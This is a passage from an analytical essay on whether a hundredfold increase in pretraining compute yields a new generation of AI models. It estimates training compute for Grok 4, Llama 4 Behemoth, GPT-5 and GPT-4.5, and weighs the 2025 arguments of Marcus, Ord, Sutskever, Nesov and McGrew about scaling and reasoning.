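xAI did not explain whether "pretraining scale" refers to chip time or to operations, and the two measures can differ severalfold. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write its own answers, which are often tens of thousands of tokens long, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chips therefore perform fewer operations per hour, because they spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. xAI's prices give a rough idea of the gap, since it charged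 five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. If xAI divided chip time equally between the two stages and the same ratio held in training, reinforcement learning would account for a sixth of the operations. A total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then consist of about 4.2 × 10²⁶ for pretraining and 0.8 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning.

The total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train, but it started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. It cautions that xAI's public statements are often vague. At 40% of peak speed, 246 million H100-hours yield only 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would take an average of about 56% of peak speed, which seems high for a run with so much text generation, unless xAI used faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

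Grok 4 did very well on some tests. It scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data, almost double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A version known as Grok 4 Heavy, which works on several attempts in parallel, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. On the ECI Grok 4 scored 147, ten points above Grok 3. The step from Grok 2 to Grok 3, with 10 to 15 times the compute, had brought seven. (The ten points include the change from a model that answered at once to one that reasoned first, and Grok 3 already had a reasoning version, so they overstate what xAI added between February and July.)

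The newsletter Transformer gave a less favorable assessment, describing Grok 4 as the model pretrained on the most data yet, but not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the newsletter that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result, because "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." He may be right, but this explanation is as hard to test for xAI as it was for Google's Gemini Ultra.

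Grok 4's base model used roughly as much pretraining compute as Grok 3, so Grok 4 adds no new point to the curve that the rule describes. An analyst who plots its scores against 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will credit pretraining with gains that came from reinforcement learning.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models, and the name encouraged people to think of it as a giant run. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives enough detail to check. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters (288 billion out of nearly two trillion) are active for any one token. Meta put its overall training mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

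$$6 \times 288 \times 10^{9} \times 30 \times 10^{12} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Llama 4 Behemoth's pretraining compute is 2.5 times the central estimate for GPT-4, and about a third more than that of Meta's previous largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Under the rule, the increase over GPT-4 is a fifth of a generation. Meta also reported using 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the whole run would take about seven weeks. xAI used about three times as many chips for Grok 3.

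In a note on compute trends, Epoch AI wrote that Behemoth exceeded three times GPT-4's compute, which is slightly more than its own table implies. The difference is within the uncertainty about how much text Meta used to train Behemoth. Meta gave 30 trillion tokens for the mixture as a whole, but it did not train every model on the same amount. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports 40 trillion for the smaller Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Behemoth's compute would be 3.3 times GPT-4's if Meta trained it on 40 trillion tokens, and 1.8 times if it used 22 trillion. Epoch labelled its estimate preliminary because the model was still in training.

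Meta claimed that the unfinished Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science tests. If so, it did this with perhaps a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute, but reinforcement learning helps most in these subjects, and Meta described using it extensively. The company had discarded 95% of its examples for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and rebuilt its software so that reinforcement learning could run on a two-trillion-parameter model. It also trained the smaller Maverick partly on Behemoth's predictions.

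Nobody outside Meta could verify the claims, because the company postponed the release and then never made the model public. The usual explanation is poor performance, and Epoch AI noted that even the published scores did not put Behemoth clearly ahead of its best rivals.

Whatever the reason, Behemoth's failure would be weak evidence against the rule and better evidence about Meta's execution. A fifth of a generation should bring only a small gain, which poorly chosen data or a fault in post-training could easily cancel. Meta had also moved away from the dense design of its earlier Llama models.

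### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Under the hundredfold rule, a model with that version number would use 100 times GPT-4's training compute, which Transformer puts at 10²⁷ FLOP. This is about half of what the central estimate for GPT-4 implies, but it is within the wide uncertainty of that estimate. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but Epoch thinks it was very likely less than GPT-4.5's.

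Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to how little compute post-training had been using. When pretraining took a hundred times as much compute as post-training, a developer could triple post-training compute for very little money. Around September 2024, with the first reasoning models, researchers found methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

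Epoch illustrates the saving by supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Tripling post-training would add $4 million to the original budget, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

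This explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or spend as much on a smaller model as it had on the larger one. According to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time and computing power for experiments. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes longer on a larger model, which is slower to generate its attempts at each task. Developers also have to build the tasks and collect good data for them. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a lab wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large run.

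OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. Many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much smaller model. He said this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. A smaller GPT-5 would also be cheaper to run, but Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

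Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Counting failed attempts and small trials, GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates, from The Information's projections, that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The compute behind a model is also harder to measure if a larger model wrote some of its training data, because part of the larger model's pretraining then contributes to the result.

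Post-training could not keep improving models for so little extra compute. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it from there would double the total compute. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and thought that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

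### The chips needed for 10²⁷ FLOP

OpenAI could hardly have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2025, even if it had wanted to. According to an estimate by You, the company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of the year, and the run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more. At 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would need almost five months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and finishing in three months would take about 320,000.

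A full hundredfold increase over GPT-4's training compute would take about 800,000 H100s, more chips than OpenAI owned. This estimate is based on leaked figures for GPT-4, which put its training run at 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. A hundred times as much compute would take 2.5 million A100s for the same period, and an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100.

Even the smaller run would have crowded out other work. OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to answer users' queries, by one estimate. If training took another 40%, only 16%, or about 80,000 chips, would remain for experiments and all other models. Tying up so much for one run "would be pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer. According to the newsletter, only xAI's Colossus was large enough to hold such a run on a single site. Other companies would have had to split it among several data centres, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4.5,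 and accept some loss of efficiency.

Sam Altman wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI would bring well over a million chips online by the end of the year, although Epoch AI thought the total probably included older types. Josh You still expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the list excluded models whose compute outsiders could not estimate.

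### The disappointment with GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many early users. With Altman's encouragement, they had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they got a group of models with software that chose between a quick answer and a slower, reasoned one. Users who had tried the previous year's reasoning models had already seen much of the improvement.

GPT-5 looked better on benchmarks. It ranked first of the 136 models that Epoch AI was tracking when it was released, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives it an ECI of 150, 14 points above GPT-4.5. Epoch also compared it with GPT-4 on METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. On a logarithmic scale, the later gain is 90% as large as the earlier one, and it took 29 months instead of 34. Epoch acknowledges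 that no single measure of long-term progress is objective, and that it chose the other benchmarks in its comparison from those that people cared about in each period.

None of these results test the hundredfold rule, because no developer increased pretraining compute a hundredfold. A user's disappointment with GPT-5 is not evidence against the rule, because the version number no longer indicated the size of the run. Nor do the good results support it. On METR's measure, OpenAI achieved nearly a generation's gain without the hundredfold increase, so a gain that large does not by itself show that pretraining has grown.

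Sceptics replied that the lack of such a model was evidence against the rule, because OpenAI had spent two years and billions of dollars and would have built something far larger if larger models were worth the money. The shortage of chips answers much of this argument, since OpenAI could not have carried out a hundredfold run even if it had wanted to. But it could have trained another model at GPT-4.5's scale and chose to train a smaller one, which is good evidence that in 2025 an extra dollar brought OpenAI more when spent on post-training than on pretraining. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute could still bring the jump that the rule predicts, but nobody was yet willing or able to pay for it.

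## The arguments of 2025 over whether the rule had failed

In 2025 people had no hundredfold run to examine, so they argued about what the tenfold runs implied. Some said the hundredfold rule had failed, while others said it had held, because ten times the compute should bring only half a generation. A third group thought forecasters had mistaken a law about loss for a law about usefulness. A fourth thought developers had found cheaper ways to improve models for the time being. Several of these views can be true at once, and much of the disagreement depended on which older model people compared with GPT-4.5.

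### Marcus's case against pure scaling

Gary Marcus declared scaling a failure two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out. Altman had just announced that Orion would be released under that name. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) reasoned that OpenAI would have called it GPT-5 if it had been good enough. He thought Orion had probably "never met the expectations so-called scaling laws had implied".

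The name GPT-4.5 is weak evidence, because OpenAI's convention is to add half a version number for ten times more pretraining compute, however good the model is. Former employees' statements that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5 are stronger evidence for Marcus's argument. But scaling laws predict loss, and OpenAI's team later said that the loss had matched the prediction. If the team is right, the scaling laws did not justify the expectations that Orion failed to meet.

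A week later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) attacked the idea that companies could reach AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs". This idea is much stronger than the hundredfold rule. Someone can expect every further hundredfold increase in compute to bring a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and still think that AGI needs new ideas, or more jumps than anyone can afford. Marcus quotes Elon Musk's 2024 forecast of an AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, so the stronger idea did have believers. But Branwen, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI had not expected AGI from a single tenfold run.

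Marcus also judged the new models by their mistakes. On GPT-4.5's release day, he wrote in *Hot take*, "Hallucinations didn't disappear today, and nor did stupid errors." He had already made the same criticism of Grok 3 in *Grok 3 Beta in Shambles*, finding its errors "awfully familiar" despite 15 times the compute of Grok 2.

Only a model that never errs could contradict this version of Marcus's case. GPT-4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test of factual recall, but both fail a test that allows no errors, as GPT-4 would have. In 2022 Marcus offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. The rule's standard for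 a new generation is the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Since that jump doesn't meet Marcus's criterion either, the criterion can't show that later jumps are smaller.

Marcus's claim in *Hot take* that scaling had at least reached "massively diminishing returns" is easier to test, but "returns" could mean the gain per operation or the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The move from GPT-3 to GPT-4 added about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brought a whole generation. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute adds about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times as much, and by the rule brings half a generation. The gain per operation therefore falls steeply even if the rule is exactly right. Only a decline in the gain from each tenfold increase would count against the rule.

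Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports a comparison by Marcus that is closer to this. Marcus argues that the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 were obvious without benchmarks, while the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement to see. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so he was comparing version numbers rather than equal multiples of compute. It would be evidence against him if a larger model without reasoning training reduced errors as much as GPT-4 did. Even that would not fully contradict him, since he also writes that scaling is useful and may be part of the solution.

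### Ord and Sutskever on smaller gains

Toby Ord, an Oxford University philosopher who wrote a series of essays on AI scaling, argued more narrowly that ten times the compute had brought a smaller practical gain than previous tenfold increases, though he had no reason to think that loss had gone off trend. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, people were astonished, both inside OpenAI and on launch day, and researchers needed new benchmarks to measure what it could do. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 seemed to him like climbing about half of one benchmark. He also cited the leaks from OpenAI and GPT-4.5's quiet launch and quick withdrawal as signs that the company shared his view.

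One critic replied that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which looked like as large an improvement as before. But GPT-4o had already scored 30.7%. If GPT-4 scored about 4%, that was nearly four-fifths of the way to GPT-4.5's 38%. Ord answered more generally that benchmarks come and go too quickly for such comparisons. He accepted that the evidence was subjective and open to dispute, but didn't think the burden of proof lay mainly on people who saw a smaller jump.

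Some customers noticed a practical gain. Aaron Levie of Box, who had tested the model on business documents, told Axios that his company was "very much in the camp of not diminishing returns yet". But he was describing one kind of task, and he expected the next gains to come from reasoning.

Judges could test Ord's claim by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and then the original GPT-4 with GPT-4.5, on new prompts of varied difficulty, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If they preferred the newer model about equally often in both comparisons, Ord would be wrong about the size of the gain. Neither side cited such a test.

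Ilya Sutskever also doubted that another hundredfold increase in compute would bring a full new generation. In November 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it would make things different "for sure", but he did not believe that "everything would be transformed". He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Companies had liked pretraining as a low-risk investment, he said, because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But the data is finite, and compute had already become very large.

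Sutskever's deeper reason was that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt, while a model needs far more examples. People also learn mathematics and programming well, though evolution can hardly have prepared them for either. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which a larger model of the same kind would not acquire.

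This is a serious argument about the limits of present methods, but it hardly counts against the hundredfold rule. GPT-4 was very different from GPT-3 and did not transform everything. If another hundredfold increase brought a jump of the same size, the rule would hold and Sutskever could still claim to have been right. His forecast conflicts with the rule only if by "different" he meant a smaller change than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and he did not specify how large a change he meant. He also granted that, judging by posts on Twitter, Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

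### Half a generation, as expected

Jack Whitaker defended the rule by arguing that GPT-4.5 had followed the scaling laws and that critics had mistaken a logarithmic curve for a failure, according to TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), a summary of an interview from April. Another defender blamed expectations, because people associated a new GPT model with a hundredfold increase in compute but, by his figures, got about fifteenfold, or 0.6 of a generation.

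The arithmetic is right, and it answers the complaint that GPT-4.5 was no GPT-5. But it shows only what the rule predicts. To show that the rule held, its defenders also needed evidence that the gain was about half as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They had Karpathy's recollection of testing GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, the SWE-bench ratio and OpenAI's unpublished loss curve, none of which can show whether the gain was that size.

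In its loosest form, this defence can't be disproved either. A logarithmic curve can have any slope, so progress could be logarithmic whether ten times the compute brought a large gain or one too small to notice. The defence becomes testable once its holders estimate the slope from earlier generations and predict how much a tenfold run should add on a given set of tests. A clear shortfall would count against it. Some also argued that one disappointing step is weak evidence about several steps together. That is reasonable after a single tenfold run, but it would become an excuse if people repeated it after each new one.

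Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI hardware on online forums, similarly argued that nobody could judge the effect of the increase in computing power expected by 2028 to 2030 from one small part of it. The number of chips available for one large training run had grown from about 24,000 A100s in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024, and he expected 400,000 of a still faster type in 2026. By 2028 to 2030, he estimated, training systems might be 1,700 to 3,500 times as powerful as the one behind GPT-4.

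*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that if the success of pretraining persuaded someone that AGI was near, and they now conclude that pretraining has stalled, they should revise that belief back by a comparable amount. The principle is sound, but the size of the revision depends on how surprising the failure would be if the rule were true.

Suppose someone gives the rule a 70% chance, and thinks that a tenfold run would strike users as only modestly better with 50% probability if the rule holds and 80% if it doesn't. (The numbers are invented.) After a lukewarm reception, the chance that the rule holds is

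$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.59$$

So the reception of GPT-4.5 should lower this person's confidence only slightly. The essay also counts the disappointment with Grok 3, which it describes as using "another" factor of ten. But Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were each a first half-step beyond GPT-4, made by different companies, and anyone who reads them as successive half-steps will wrongly conclude that a full generation has already failed.

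### Why the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 felt larger

Ord's argument depends on a contrast with the previous half-step. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5. If that increase amazed people and a similar later increase did not, the later one would seem to have brought less improvement.

Timing explains part of the difference. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 by less than four months, so users saw the whole improvement at once. GPT-4.5 came nearly two years after GPT-4, and tmychow thinks the many models released in between were the biggest reason for the disappointment. OpenAI alone had released updates to GPT-4, then GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models.

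In a comment on *On GPT-4.5*, Nesov argued that there were few well-known models at each level of compute before ChatGPT, but that by 2025 models of intermediate ability had filled the gaps. He compared this to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. He expected anyone who tried GPT-4.5 alongside the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to see a clear difference.

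He is probably right, but the crowded market explains only why users noticed so little difference on release day, not how much of the total improvement came from the larger training run.

GPT-4 also launched with abilities that had little to do with scale. In a demonstration that tmychow recalls, it turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. GPT-3.5 could not do this because it did not accept images. Part of the amazement in 2023 was therefore a reaction to image input, which OpenAI could introduce only once.

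The compute estimate for GPT-3.5 is also very uncertain. If GPT-3.5 used no more compute than GPT-3, the step to GPT-4 was about 67-fold, or 0.9 of a generation, and it would be unsurprising that this step felt much bigger than the one to GPT-4.5. If GPT-3.5 used more, the step to GPT-4 was smaller, and the contrast would be harder to reconcile with the rule.

The scaling law is another reason to expect a smaller gain, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about two-thirds as much as the previous one. If usefulness rose in proportion to the fall in loss, Ord's impression of a smaller step would match the law, and the rule's assumption of equal jumps would be wrong.

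### Which model to compare with GPT-4.5

Post-training had made the GPT-4 models of 2024 much better than the original. Ord saw a problem whether or not OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same improvements. If it had, the model's small lead over GPT-4o shows that ten times the compute adds little. If it had not, he wanted to know why OpenAI would neglect the most expensive model it had ever trained.

OpenAI said it had scaled up GPT-4.5's post-training as well as its pretraining, though without the reinforcement learning used for the reasoning models. That makes GPT-4o a reasonable baseline if it used about as much pretraining compute as the original GPT-4.

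Nesov disputed this. Developers had tens of thousands of H100s by 2023, and he thought it plausible that some 2024 models had used four or five times GPT-4's compute, and that GPT-4.5 had used only three or four times as much as those models. Together, these figures put GPT-4.5 at 12 to 20 times GPT-4's compute, close to the range of the hardware estimates. Elsewhere he put the step from the 2024 models to GPT-4.5 at three to five times.

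Nesov's figure would require GPT-4o to have trained on a great deal of text. If GPT-4o had as many active parameters as GPT-4 and four times the compute, it must have trained on 52 trillion tokens, four times the 13 trillion reported for GPT-4. GPT-4o's much lower price suggests a smaller network, which would have needed even more tokens to use that much compute. OpenAI could have repeated text or added images and audio, so Nesov may be right, but outsiders don't know how much compute went into GPT-4o.

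He also proposed comparing GPT-4.5 with recent Chinese models that used modern methods and about a hundred times less compute. One of his examples was a DeepSeek reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3, on which the company built its reasoning models, is a better match because, like GPT-4.5, it answers without long reasoning. By the usual formula, V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 used about 90 times as much, at 3 × 10²⁶.

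| Baseline for GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5's multiple of its compute | Generations under the rule | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 of March 2023 | 10 | 0.5 | Includes two years of other improvements |
| Improved models of 2024, on Nesov's estimate | 3 to 5 | 0.24 to 0.35 | Nobody outside knows these models' compute |
| DeepSeek V3 | About 90 | 0.98 | Different company, data and post-training |

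GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek V3 are nearly a full generation apart in pretraining compute. On published scores, GPT-4.5 led by 38 percentage points in factual recall and by 12 in graduate-level science, but was slightly behind on competition mathematics and on Aider's coding test. This counts against the rule, because that much extra compute should improve coding and mathematics too. However, DeepSeek may have concentrated its post-training on those subjects, in which case its scores there reflect post-training more than the base model.

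The fair baseline depends on the question. A customer should compare GPT-4.5 with the other models on sale at the time. Someone who wants to know what a decade of larger runs might bring should compare it with the original GPT-4 and accept that the difference also reflects better methods. Testing the rule itself requires the controlled comparison, which no developer has published.

### Loss and usefulness

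Some participants thought that the rule had never followed from the scaling laws. Marcus had written in 2022 that predicting words in a sentence was "not tantamount to" the deep comprehension that true AI would need. Lockwood concluded more mildly, in his notes on OpenAI's discussion of the run, that the team could predict the test loss, but that loss had no straightforward relationship with how good people thought the model was. According to Dubach, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that when researchers say an ability "emerges" at scale, they are admitting that they did not know it was coming.

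Ord imagined a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its average prediction error would keep falling as it read more rhymes, but it would become no more useful. He suspected that something similar was happening to real models. GPT-4 had already trained on most books and much of recorded knowledge, so another few trillion tokens of Reddit comments might improve its predictions without adding much of value.

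The illustration works only if the test text resembles the extra training text. A model trained on more nursery rhymes would predict other nursery rhymes better, but not a company's private software. OpenAI's team measured GPT-4.5's loss on private code of this kind and said it was as expected. If that is accurate, the model learned something about professional programming from the additional data, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Ord's suggestion.

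A critic of Ord argued more broadly that a model has to represent the things a text describes to predict it well, so loss and ability can't be completely unrelated. The critic thought the choice of data to scale up was what mattered, and by 2025 developers were adding carefully made synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On this view, Ord's argument would apply to training on average internet text but not to training in general. Ord had made much the same point himself, so little disagreement remained.

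The claim that scaling laws describe loss is true whatever a new model can do, so no release could refute it. It also can't explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people, because it would be just as true if the model had astonished them. Ord's version is stronger because it implies that each further reduction in loss is worth less than the one before. A series of increasingly large models would be evidence against it if, past GPT-4's level, their abilities kept rising in step with the fall in their loss on a fixed body of unseen text.

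### Cheaper gains from reasoning

Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI, thought the field had found a better use for its compute. In the thread that Axios quotes, he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was "waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". He used "log-linear" to mean that each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

McGrew explained this in June 2025 in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. A large pretraining run occupies a whole data centre for months. The next run can benefit a little from better algorithms, but mostly it has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years to build. Reasoning, by contrast, was a new technique with many easy improvements left. OpenAI went from the preview of o1 to o3, which could use tools while it reasoned, in about half a year.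 He expected this progress to slow as the easy improvements ran out.

McGrew's argument is about how much compute a gain requires, so it is compatible with both the claim that GPT-4.5 delivered half a generation and the claim that it delivered less. He also predicted that the advantage of reasoning would be temporary.

Ord's own calculations, from October 2025, support that prediction more than he acknowledged. He estimated from OpenAI's charts that a hundred times more compute per answer raised a model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, and that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more compute for the same gain, or twice as many factors of ten. Other estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining was worth about a thousandfold increase in compute per answer. Ord therefore concluded that the compute used for reinforcement learning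 would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation.

Early increases in such training added little to total training compute because it began so small. Once it used as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Ord expected the leading companies to reach that point soon. He also thought that pretraining had stalled, so he concluded that future gains from compute would come mainly from letting models think for longer.

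His figures also imply a different choice. If a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning equals a hundredfold increase in pretraining, then a tenfold increase in the first equals about a 2.2-fold increase in the second. With $P$ for the compute spent on pretraining and $r$ for the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining, the extra costs are

$$\underbrace{9rP}_{\text{ten times the reinforcement learning}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{1.15P}_{\text{2.2 times the pretraining}}$$

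The two are equal when $r$ is about 0.13. Below that ratio, getting the gain takes less compute with reinforcement learning than with pretraining, and above it the reverse is true. This is a numerical form of McGrew's prediction that pretraining becomes attractive again well before the two stages use equal compute.

The numbers are rough. OpenAI's charts had no values on their compute axes, and the main evidence comes from a single mathematics exam. The calculation leaves out the higher cost of running a larger model. It also assumes that a hundredfold increase in pretraining still improves models as much as it used to, which is disputed. If Ord is right that the practical gain has shrunk, companies should wait longer before they return to pretraining.

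"Waiting" can become another claim that no result contradicts if nobody says how long the wait should last. McGrew's account can be tested because he said that the easy gains from reasoning would run out and that new data centres would open. If both happened and companies still chose not to train larger base models, or trained them and gained almost nothing, his account would be wrong.

### Why OpenAI did not build a reasoning model on GPT-4.5 at once

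OpenAI did not use GPT-4.5 as the base for o3, although a stronger base model might have made a stronger reasoning model. Ord took this as a sign of what the company thought of GPT-4.5. He added that if OpenAI ruled it out because a reasoning version would cost too much or answer too slowly, those were serious drawbacks of larger models in general.

OpenAI really was short of chips. Altman said that the company was "out of GPUs", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. In the launch post that *On GPT-4.5* reproduces, he promised tens of thousands more within a week and hundreds of thousands soon after. But the shortage doesn't rebut Ord's argument, because OpenAI still had to decide which projects got the chips it had, and it chose smaller models.

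Nesov offered a more specific reason. A model runs efficiently only if its parameters fit in the memory of one group of closely connected chips. He estimated that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters, at the top of Lambert's range. At one byte each, they would take up 7 terabytes. The best widely available Nvidia server had eight chips and 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the model would have had to be spread over at least five servers linked by slower connections. Nvidia's new racks of 72 chips had about 13.7 terabytes, enough for the whole model, but companies were only starting to receive them in large numbers in 2025.

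The limit matters more for a reasoning model than for an ordinary chatbot, because a reasoning model has to write long answers during reinforcement learning as well as for customers. A model that is slow to run is therefore also slow to train with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on very large models was possible, though their memory needs made it expensive. xAI trained Grok 4 by reinforcement learning on a very large scale in the first half of 2025, and Meta built software to do the same with its two-trillion-parameter Behemoth. OpenAI could probably have made a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 if it had thought the result worth the chips and the delay. Epoch AI took a similar view, attributing GPT-5 to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

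OpenAI's choice therefore shows what it expected to gain per chip in 2025. Ord is right that high running costs are a drawback of scale. But a company that fully believed the hundredfold rule could have made the same choice, because it could learn a new method more cheaply and quickly on a small model.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for later years. If hardware was the main obstacle, OpenAI should have applied heavy reinforcement learning to a model of GPT-4.5's size or larger once it had enough of the new racks. One forecast from late 2025 was that OpenAI would do this, using either GPT-4.5's own base model or one from a corrected second run. If OpenAI had the racks and still used smaller base models, Ord's explanation would look much stronger.

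## Measurements of what ten times the compute buys

GPT-4.5's defenders in 2025 said that progress was logarithmic, but they seldom said how much a tenfold increase in compute should add. Four statistical studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate that gain. They use different models and tests, and two compare GPT-4.5 with the trend.

### A trend line from Meta's Llama models

In the post that gives three estimates of GPT-4's compute, tmychow also looked for a case where a developer had changed little except the amount of pretraining. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Meta's methods probably improved little in that time, so differences in the models' benchmark scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow fitted those scores to pretraining compute and extended the fit to GPT-4.5, at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 was "on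 track with, if not beating" the trend.

The trend is based on only eight models from one company, and applying it to GPT-4.5 means extrapolating well beyond them. If Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of the figure for GPT-4.5. That sevenfold gap is nearly as large as the tenfold step under dispute. The upper end of the trend also depends heavily on the 405-billion-parameter model, because the next largest has only 70 billion parameters.

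The Llama models also differ from a balanced series. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that Meta trained them all on the same body of text. The small models were therefore trained on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla formula recommends, and each larger model comes closer to the recommended balance. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 15 trillion tokens, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters cuts the reducible loss by 45%, compared with 32% for a balanced run with the same increase in compute. From 70 billion to 405 billion, the figures are 33% and 27%. A trend fitted to these models is therefore probably a little too steep for GPT-4.5, which makes GPT-4.5's result more impressive.

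Differences between the companies could have the opposite effect. GPT-4.5 came out after all the Llama 3 models, and OpenAI may have better methods than Meta. Either advantage could have put GPT-4.5 on the trend even if the extra compute achieved less than expected.

tmychow's second calculation avoids comparing the two companies' scores directly. It starts from GPT-4 and uses the Llama trend only to predict the improvement. But it also assumes that better methods made compute four times as effective each year. Over two years that is a factor of 16, so the tenfold increase in physical compute becomes a 160-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the larger run supplies less than half of that. The two calculations gave very similar results, so GPT-4.5 improved about as much as a larger run and two years of better methods together should have improved it. The result can't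 show how much came from each.

### The gain on one exam, across 809 models

Results from a larger sample depend less on any one model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

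Mertens and colleagues converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. With $y$ for the share of right answers and $C$ for training compute, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \text{constant} + 0.789\,\log_{10}C + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{remainder}$$

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the company term captures one developer's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to a single model.

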